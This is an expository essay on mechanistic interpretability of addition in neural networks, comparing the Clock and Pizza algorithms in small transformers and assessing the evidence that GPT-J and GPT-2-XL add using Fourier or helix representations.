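A swap experiment can compare only algorithms that someone has already thought of, and researchers can easily miss one. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explained in detail how a small network does modular addition. A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a closely related network places numbers on the same kind of circles and gets every answer right, but adds in a different way. These networks are far simpler than a language model, so researchers can check an explanation against every possible input.

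Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12. Eight hours after 9 o'clock is 5 o'clock because 9 + 8 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 12.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its input is the two numbers and an equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems, and at first it memorized these but could not solve the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other problems rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

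The trained network represents each number on several circles. At frequency *k*, the number *n* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*n*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle *k* times. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six are strong in the embeddings, and later parts of the network use five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention and MLP layers then add the angles of *a* and *b* using two identities from trigonometry:

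$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer compares the result with the angle of every possible answer *c* and adds up the frequencies, each with its own weight *α*:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. With only one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998. But different wrong answers score high at each frequency, so the right answer's total over five frequencies is clearly the highest. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock.

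On the 12-hour face, 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The identities give (−0.87, 0.5), which is the position of 5, at 150°. The logit is 1 for 5, 0.87 for 4 and 6, and −1 for 11, which is opposite 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.73.

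| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 of the 512 MLP neurons replaced by simple formulas, each with one frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logits replaced by the weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything removed from the logits except the five frequencies | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only ten directions of MLP activity kept (a sine and a cosine per frequency) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
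| Those ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. These results leave little doubt that the network uses these five frequencies. They are weaker evidence for how it combines them, because any algorithm using the same circles would break under the same ablations. The most specific result is that the sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits.

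### The same circles, used differently

To add angles in this way, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it computes a weight from some tokens and multiplies it by information from another. To find out what happens without this ability, Zhong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 and fixed its attention so that it always takes the same amount from each position. The network still learned the task perfectly, using an algorithm they called the Pizza.

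The Pizza starts by averaging the two embeddings. On each circle, this gives the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big),\; \sin\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)\Big)$$

For 9 + 8 the midpoint is (−0.25, −0.93), at an angle of 255°. For 2 + 3, which also makes 5, it is at 75°, on the other side of the centre. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 5 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the line closest to the midpoint, which amounts to deciding which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. The MLP does this by doubling the angle. Twice 75° is 150°, and twice 255° is 510°, which is also 150° after a full turn. The result is the same logit as the Clock's, multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre:

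$$\text{logit}(c) = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle.

| Problem | Angle between the numbers | Clock's logit for the right answer | Pizza's logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 = 4 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 8 = 5 | 30° | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 = 3 | 90° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 9 + 4 = 1 | 150° | 1 | 0.26 |
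| 9 + 3 = 12 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer gets a logit of 0. The midpoints for 8 + 2 = 10 and 7 + 1 = 8 are also at the centre. Since all three problems have the same midpoint, no later step can recover their different answers from this circle. The Clock can still tell them apart. For 9 + 3, its formulas give (1, 0), the position of 12.

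With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite, and the network needs other circles for them. The Pizza that Zhong and colleagues studied mainly uses frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the extra factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. If the three frequencies have equal weights, the right answer still scores highest, but by only 0.07, compared with 1.06 when the two numbers are equal.

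The network also has a more specific remedy: each main circle has a companion on which the numbers go round twice as fast. On a clock face, 9 and 3 both land at 180° on the faster circle, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. The network reverses this midpoint, which gives (1, 0), and compares it directly with the answers on the slower circle, where only 12 is at (1, 0). Doubling the midpoint's angle would not identify the answer, because 6 and 12 are both at 0° on the faster circle. The companion's contribution to the logit is −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). It helps when the numbers are far apart and works against the right answer when they are close, so the main circle needs more weight. If the companion has half the weight, the combined factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas the main circle's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1.

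Zhong and colleagues concluded that the companions matter little in the finished network, because the three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, while the three companions alone reached 16.7%. (Elsewhere in the paper, they report 91.4% for a version of the network with three circles.) Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the companions matter more, because these faster circles compensate for the Pizza's failures and explain why the logits of supposed Pizza networks look more like the Clock's than a Pizza network's should.

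### Two tests that tell the algorithms apart

A good fit to the Clock's formula is poor evidence that a network uses the Clock. If a network ran a pure Pizza on one circle, the Clock's formula would still explain 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in its logits. Adding a companion with half the weight would raise the figure to 98%, above the 95% that Nanda and colleagues found. Zhong and colleagues got a clearer contrast by keeping only one circle of their network at a time. The Pizza's formula then explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock's about 75%.

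They also devised two measures that don't depend on fitting a formula. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. The Pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving *a* depends on where *b* is. For 9 and 8, the direction that most raises the logit of 5 is 270° for the first embedding and 240° for the second. The similarity of these directions is the cosine of the angle between them, 0.87. For 9 and 3 the similarity is −1, and the average over all pairs is 0. Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient symmetry of 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention.

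Distance irrelevance uses the logit of the right answer. It measures how much this logit varies among problems with the same difference *a* − *b*, compared with how much it varies over all problems:

$$q = \frac{\text{average standard deviation among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{standard deviation over all pairs}}$$

In a pure Pizza the difference determines the logit, so *q* is 0. A perfect Clock would give every right answer the same logit, which makes *q* 0/0, or undefined. Real networks have some irregularities, and if these are unrelated to the difference, *q* is close to 1. The network with fixed attention had a *q* of 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention had a *q* of 0.85.

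A symmetric gradient rules out the Clock but is not enough to identify a Pizza. In a network with fixed attention, the MLP receives only the sum of what the two numbers contribute, so the gradient is almost guaranteed to be symmetric whatever the MLP does next. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza.

The best evidence comes from an intervention that should affect the two algorithms differently. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the extra factor implies. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

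The algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of ordinary and fixed attention and found a sharp change from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. In wider networks, the change happened at a higher share. Some networks may combine the two algorithms, using some circles as Clocks and others as Pizzas. But these results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Many of the other networks also solved the task perfectly, with numbers arranged along lines or more complicated curves. The team left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

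### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every input and showed that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues studied how it does this and found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a preferred direction on that frequency's circle. A neuron fires when the midpoint lies within 90° of this direction, and fires more strongly the closer the midpoint is to it. When it fires, it raises the logits of answers near twice its preferred angle.

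Suppose six neurons have preferred directions 60° apart, starting at 0°. The midpoint for 9 + 8 is at 255°, so only three fire.

| Preferred direction | Activity | Raises answers near |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | 0.26 | 0° |
| 240° | 0.97 | 120° |
| 300° | 0.71 | 240° |

Adding three arrows with these lengths and directions gives an arrow at about 159°. This is closer to 5, the right answer, at 150° than to 6 at 180°, so even six neurons are enough to get the right answer. Twelve evenly spaced neurons would give exactly 150° in this example.

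With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral over all preferred directions:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the required logit, apart from the distance factor. The real MLP approximates this integral with a sum, like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one per neuron. In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the angle on the output side was almost exactly twice the angle on the input side. They confirmed their results on another 150 transformers.

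Yip and colleagues judged the explanation by whether it saves work. Someone who has to run the MLP on every pair of numbers to know what it does has only described its behaviour. They used the integral to calculate limits on the MLP's error from its weights, without trying every pair. This is a stricter standard than an ablation, because no one could calculate such limits from a vague explanation involving circles.

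### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, the hours that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 are 1, 5 and 9, and those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11. Only 5 is in both groups.

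A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split into smaller factors, so this method does not apply exactly. But placing the numbers on a circle still sorts them into approximate groups. At frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 are neighbours on the circle, and a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds a little less to each of the others in turn. Each frequency narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

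They also calculate how many frequencies a network needs. If it draws *m* frequencies at random and gives them equal weights, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer leads every other by more than *δm*, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where *n* is the modulus. With *δ* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.95, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 and eight for a modulus of 590. When McCracken and colleagues trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs on a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with it, for which the exact groups exist. In one important case the number was much higher. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding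 embeddings or depth changes this.

The general algorithm describes something all these networks share but leaves out how they differ. The calculation above assumes logits of the Clock's form, without the Pizza's extra factor, so it can't predict that a Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail "algorithm" is meant to cover, but they respond differently to interventions either way.

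### What a necessary and sufficient component leaves open

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single running state. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, found that such a network also uses a few frequencies to add modulo 113. Its six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) include none of the five in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Removing any one of the six left the accuracy at 99.4% or more, so by that test no single frequency is necessary, but removing several lowered the accuracy further.

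| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.9% (chance) |

The network therefore contains at least six five-frequency circuits that solve the task almost perfectly, and one four-frequency circuit that solves it completely. A researcher who searched for the smallest sufficient circuit and stopped at the first success would report only one of them. Nanda and colleagues did find that removing single frequencies had an effect, but they measured loss, which can rise a great deal while the top answer stays the same.

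Two networks, or two parts of one network, may each have a necessary and sufficient set of components but use those sets differently. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one transformer on modular addition in two artificial languages that share no tokens. In each language, they picked the five strongest frequencies in the MLP. They did the same for networks that learned subtraction or a second task alongside addition. Keeping only the five frequencies preserved an average accuracy of 94% to 100%, depending on the tasks, while removing them lowered accuracy by 99 to 100 percentage points. They state that these results do not show that the two languages use the same frequencies or the same complete circuit.

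Further tests showed that the two languages can share directions in the activations without encoding answers the same way. In networks trained only on addition, the answers in both languages varied along nearly the same eight directions, and removing the directions found for one language destroyed the network's ability to add in the other. But when Riemenschneider and Frank took an activation from a problem in one language and read the answer with the other language's output tokens, the answer was right only 1.1% of the time, about the rate of guessing.

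Learning modular addition doesn't require the network to match up the numbers in the two languages. If we relabel every operand *x* as 3*x* + 10 and every answer *x* as 3*x* + 20, then 5 + 6 = 11 becomes 25 + 28 = 53, which is still correct. A modulus of 113 allows 12,656 relabelings of this kind, and correct answers alone don't distinguish between them. Multiplying the labels also turns one frequency into another, which helps explain why separately trained networks settle on different frequencies. When Riemenschneider and Frank added a second task, choosing the larger of two numbers, only the original labels fitted both tasks. The network then represented matching answers in the two languages in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.02 without the second task.

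### When several explanations fit

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely. With modular addition alone, the meaning of a direction in one language is not identifiable from answers in the other. Explanations of networks can have the same problem. Sun and Toneva report that Méloux and others (2025) showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits in the same network.

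*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this problem central to a broader criticism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis they used tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper gives an equivalent example for language models. In a version of BERT with random weights, an uncorrected analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews found activations that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

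Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations in this example, but the paper argues that interpretability has deeper problems. One is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when a researcher finds that a probe can read a sum and concludes that the network computes it. Another is that incompatible explanations can fit equally well. With probes and similar methods, this happens because many models of the activations predict the same data (underspecification). With ablation and patching, it happens when a network contains several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the behaviour (overdetermination). Accepting only certain kinds of explanation helps with underspecification. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, such as removing several of Rangamani's frequencies at once.

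The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical model of the network. A researcher should state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. If the only question is which answer a network gives, the Clock and the Pizza are equally good explanations of any network that always answers correctly, but only one of them fits if the questions include how the logits vary with *a* − *b*.

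It also recommends comparing the network with one that has random weights or one from an earlier stage of training. Nanda and colleagues in effect made the second comparison. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, while the network was memorizing, it could still fit the training problems with the five frequencies removed, but later it could not. Their method therefore does not find the Clock in every network that answers its training problems correctly.

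The dispute is partly philosophical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, the search for the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. It favours a pragmatic view, on which a good explanation is one that helps people predict and control the network. A realist can reply that there can be a fact about which algorithm a network uses even when we lack the evidence to identify it. Before 2023 nobody could have distinguished a Clock from a Pizza, but the networks already differed in their gradients and in the problems they would fail with a single circle. Overdetermination is also compatible with realism, since a complete description can include every mechanism present. The causal account of Geiger, Harding and Icard supports the realist's reply, because on that account whether a network carries out an algorithm depends on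 how it would respond to interventions.

The realist reply works well for the Clock and the Pizza, where the rival accounts make different predictions and researchers have tested them. It is weaker when researchers have to choose a level of detail or a class of alignment maps before there is a definite fact to find. McCracken and colleagues can describe both networks as one algorithm without getting any measurement wrong, and almost any algorithm matches a network if the alignment maps are unrestricted. In such cases, a pragmatist can fairly ask what purpose the choice serves.

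Sun and Toneva try to avoid part of the problem by testing whether two networks share an algorithm without having to identify it. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then checks whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. They tested it on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks per algorithm. On a scale from 0 to 1, networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method could help show whether an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one. For trained language models, though, using it requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit,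 so any ambiguity in finding the circuit also affects the comparison.

### What a finite number of experiments can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask when experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism at all, and how many it takes. Their answer depends on the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. They define *D*\* as the average amount of information that one trial provides for telling the actual mechanism from that rival, when the researcher divides the trials in the best way among the available experiments. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials will help. Otherwise, a procedure that wrongly accepts the claim with probability at most *α*, and is sure to accept it in the end if it is true, needs on average at least

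$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Suppose that swapping a certain subspace produces the predicted answer 90% of the time, and that a researcher accepts a 5% risk of error. Certifying that the success rate is above 50% takes at least 8 swaps on average. Certifying that it is above 85% takes about 275, and above 89% about 5,700.

More trials do not make up for an uninformative experiment. If two networks solve every problem, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza, *D*\* is zero when a researcher sees only their answers. It is also zero for the last-digit swap in 36 + 59, because column addition and the rough-size method predict the same answer. He et al. give an exact example with two small networks of noisy units, one with feedback and one without. The two behave identically when a researcher sets the input and reads the output after two steps, but recording a single internal unit gives odds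 of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

They also show that equally accurate networks can differ in the size of their circuits. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of units that, when swapped, transferred the answer from another input more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. When choosing between two names, GPT-2 Small needed three attention heads, while five models with the same architecture needed two each.

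He and colleagues then registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted how many interventions each would take to certify. They certified 220, 89% of them within the predicted range. These claims concern how few components are enough to carry an answer. A similar certificate for arithmetic would show that a small set of components carries the sum, but those components could still compute it as a Clock, as a Pizza or in some way not yet described. To rule out one algorithm, researchers need an experiment for which it predicts a different result than the others do. Kantamneni and Tegmark's claim that pretrained language models add with a Clock needs the same kind of test, but in much larger networks, where nobody can examine every neuron and every input.

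## The claim that language models add by rotating a number helix

To show that a pretrained model adds with a Clock, researchers first need evidence that its answers depend on periodic patterns. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for this evidence in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly.

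They multiplied the output of each attention and MLP module by the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into logits, to see which answers got higher logits. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher logits to even numbers, and many other MLPs gave higher logits to numbers near 108. Attention in layer 40 gave higher logits to numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

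### Removing waves from GPT-2-XL

Any list of logits for the numbers from 0 to 520 is a sum of waves, where wave *k* repeats every 520/*k* numbers. Zhou and colleagues call a wave high-frequency if *k* is at least 50, which means a period of 10.4 or less. They found the strongest peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which are all in this group.

To remove a group of waves, they replaced a module's output *x* with the nearest vector *y* that adds nothing to those waves in the logits:

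$$\min_y \|x-y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad B\,F\,W\,y = 0$$

The matrix *W* turns the output into logits for the numbers, *F* splits the logits into waves, and *B* selects the waves to remove. The table shows the accuracy that remained with this filter applied in every layer.

| Modules filtered | Low-frequency waves removed | High-frequency waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
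| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The kind of error also depended on which waves were removed. Without low-frequency waves in the MLPs, the model was off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high-frequency waves in attention, its errors were all smaller than 6. General damage to the model would probably not produce such distinct errors. The number of directions removed doesn't explain the results either. There are about four times as many high-frequency waves as low-frequency ones, yet removing them from the MLPs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

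Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly performs modular addition. The claim about attention is less secure. Removing high-frequency waves lowered accuracy by 21 points in attention and 2 in the MLPs, but by 73 in both together, so the MLPs can supply much of the last digit when attention does not. The filter also selects waves by what a module writes directly to the logits, so it could miss an MLP that works out the last digit and stores it in another form for a later attention head to write to the logits.

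All four members of this team also worked on the later study by Fu and colleagues, which calls it unreliable to infer modular structure from Fourier spectra and lists the team's 2024 paper among those that did so. The filtering experiment avoids much of that criticism because it measures how filtering changes the model's answers. It shows that the fine-tuned model needs both kinds of wave, but not how the model combines 15 and 93 to produce them.

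A model can also learn to add fairly well without such waves. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the addition questions from scratch, it reached 94.4% accuracy with no peaks at short periods in its embeddings or logits, and its answers were never off by more than 2. GPT-2 Small reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it fixed number embeddings from the pretrained model. The outcome was the same with five random starting points. The pretrained embeddings clearly help a model learn to add exactly, and their periodic structure is a plausible reason, though they also carry other information about numbers.

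### The argument for a Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark make a stronger claim, that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two-digit numbers with the Clock algorithm. They argue from four premises:

1. The model represents each operand as a generalized helix, which combines a line with circles at periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.
2. The model uses this helix to add, because inserting a fitted helix in place of the real activation restores most of the effect on the answer.
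3. The last token holds a helix for the sum, which they write as helix(*a* + *b*).
4. In GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build this helix from those of the operands, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read it to raise the logit of the answer.

They conclude that the models rotate the operands' helices, like the hand of a clock, to reach the helix of the sum.

### Fitting a helix to the operands

At layer *l*, the formula for the residual stream at the token of an operand *a* is

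$$h_a^{l} = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

With four periods, *B*(*a*) has nine entries: the number *a* itself, and a cosine and sine for each period. For 36, the cosine and sine are (1, 0) at period 2, (0.31, 0.95) at period 5, (−0.81, −0.59) at period 10 and (−0.64, 0.77) at period 100. The sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine entries vary with *a*. The matrix *C* gives each entry a direction in the residual stream. To find *C*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduce the activations to their first 100 principal components, fit these to the entries by linear regression and convert the result back to the full space.

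Several checks make it unlikely that the formula fits only because it is flexible. A helix fitted to 80% of the operands still did better than the baselines on the other 20%. Patching with a helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no real effect. When the researchers fitted a circle with period 100 to numbers that do not end in 3, each number ending in 3 landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

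The choice of periods is less certain. The peak at period 2 appears in an analysis of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, probably because a series with an odd number of points has no wave with a period of exactly 2. Later patching and neuron experiments gave better reasons to keep this period.

The helix is also hard to distinguish from a decimal-digit code, because three of its circles depend only on the last digit and the rest tracks size. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. A good fit is therefore evidence that the model represents a number's size and last digit, but weaker evidence that it represents the last digit as an angle.

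### Patching with the fitted helix

To test whether the model uses the helix, they run it on a problem such as 42 + 59 and replace the activation at "42" with the fitted helix for 36. They then measure how much the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59, rises:

$$LD = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(a+b) - \text{logit}_{\text{unpatched}}(a+b)$$

They average this over 100 pairs of problems that the model solves. For comparison, they also insert the whole activation from 36 + 59, its first nine principal components, a fit with circles but no line, and a fit with powers of *a* up to the ninth. The table gives GPT-J's results on addition and five other tasks, using the best layer for each method.

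| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

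For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and the principal components recover 73%. Most of the helix's effect comes from the circles, since leaving out the line reduces the effect by only 0.38. Removing the helix directions from the operand's activation hurts addition about as much as removing the entire activation, which is good evidence that GPT-J needs the information in those directions to add.

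The helix does worse than the principal components on three other tasks. One of them, solving *x* − *a* = 0, only requires the model to repeat the number, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. The activation must therefore contain something else that the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that other tasks may rely on additional structure. Addition may too, since the helix falls 1.13 short of the whole activation on that task.

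The test measures the rise in one logit, not whether 95 overtakes 101, the answer to 42 + 59, which limits what it proves. The comparison also somewhat favours the helix, because the principal components follow whatever varies most in the activations, while the helix is built from functions of the number, which the researchers chose. A code with one vector for each tens digit and one for each units digit would have been a closer comparison.

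The patch changes an operand before the model has added anything. If the patch succeeds, it shows that the model can read 36 from the helix, but the model would have to read 36 whatever method it used to add 36 and 59.

### From the operands to the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark model the activation at "=" as the sum of three helices, one each for *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. In some layers of GPT-J, patching in the *a* + *b* helix alone, which uses nine functions, had a stronger effect than patching in 27 principal components. This result would be surprising if the model did not represent the sum in roughly this form.

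But the formula is probably incomplete. Sums run up to 198, and all four circles repeat after 100, so only the line distinguishes 45 from 145. Among the neurons that affect the logits most, the researchers unexpectedly found many whose contributions repeat every 200 numbers. They suggest that these neurons may separate sums below 100 from larger ones.

To find out which components produce the sum, the researchers patched attention heads and MLPs at the last token. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored 84% of the effect of patching all of them together. They sorted these 20 heads by whether a helix for the operands or for the sum could replace the head's output, and by how much of the head's effect went directly to the logits.

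- Eleven heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the operands to the last token.
- Five heads, all but one in layers 24 to 26, write the sum to the logits.
- Four heads in layers 15 to 18 do some of both.

The five late heads attend mainly to the last token itself and take their input from earlier MLPs. Heads like these may explain why attention seemed to compute the last digit in GPT-2-XL, because a head that passes on a result has the same effect on the logits as one that computes it. But the two models differ, and nobody has traced the same heads in both.

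The eleven MLPs in layers 14 to 27, excluding 15, 24 and 25, restored 95% of the effect of all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix(*a* + *b*) accounts for a growing share of each MLP's effect, and most of that effect passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the helix describes the outputs less well, and more of the effect goes straight to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the earlier group builds the helix for the sum and the later group reads it.

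### What single neurons read

An MLP's output cannot show what it was computed from, so they also examined the neurons' preactivations, the values that enter each neuron's activation function. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons) and replaced the rest with their average activity. GPT-J still solved about 80% of a set of test problems that the full model solves.

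The preactivations of these neurons rise and fall periodically with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The researchers fitted each one with

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \Big[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\Big) \Big]$$

where *T* takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each neuron has 27 adjustable numbers, which set the slopes, heights and shifts. When the researchers replaced the real preactivations with the fitted ones, accuracy was about 75% of what the real ones gave. If the comparison is with the 80% above, the fitted neurons solve about 60% of the problems.

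The fits depend mostly on the terms for *a* and *b* in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on the terms for *a* + *b* from layer 19 onward. This matches the split in the MLPs' outputs, and the agreement is the best evidence for two stages. The two measurements are taken at opposite ends of the MLP, so a flaw in one would not automatically produce the same boundary in the other.

The neuron experiments also show why it matters to count correct answers. Ablating some neurons raised the average logit of the correct answer while lowering accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the ablation raised the logit a great deal on a few problems and not at all on others, so they used accuracy to decide how many neurons to keep.

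The final step, from the helix to the logits, fits the Clock only loosely. About 700 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect, and most of them are in layer 19 or later. Their contributions to the logits are periodic, but simple trigonometric functions do not describe them well. In Nanda and colleagues' small network, by contrast, a sum of cosines closely matches the logits.

### The step that nobody has isolated

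All four premises could be true of a network that does not rotate anything. Imagine one that has memorized the last digit for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. Its neuron for 6 and 9 has the preactivation

$$\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(a-6)\Big) + \cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}(b-9)\Big)$$

This equals 2 when *a* ends in 6 and *b* ends in 9, and is at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits. With a threshold of 1.9, the neuron fires only for that pair and then writes the point for 5 on a circle with period 10. Other neurons could estimate the size of the sum in a similar way.

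In this network, the operands and the sum lie on circles, early neurons read the operands, and later neurons read the sum. The neuron for the last digits 6 and 9 even matches the formula that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted. But changing that neuron to write the point for 4 would make the network output 94 for 36 + 59, while sums with other pairs of last digits would still be correct. This could not happen in a Clock, because it has no separate entry for 6 and 9.

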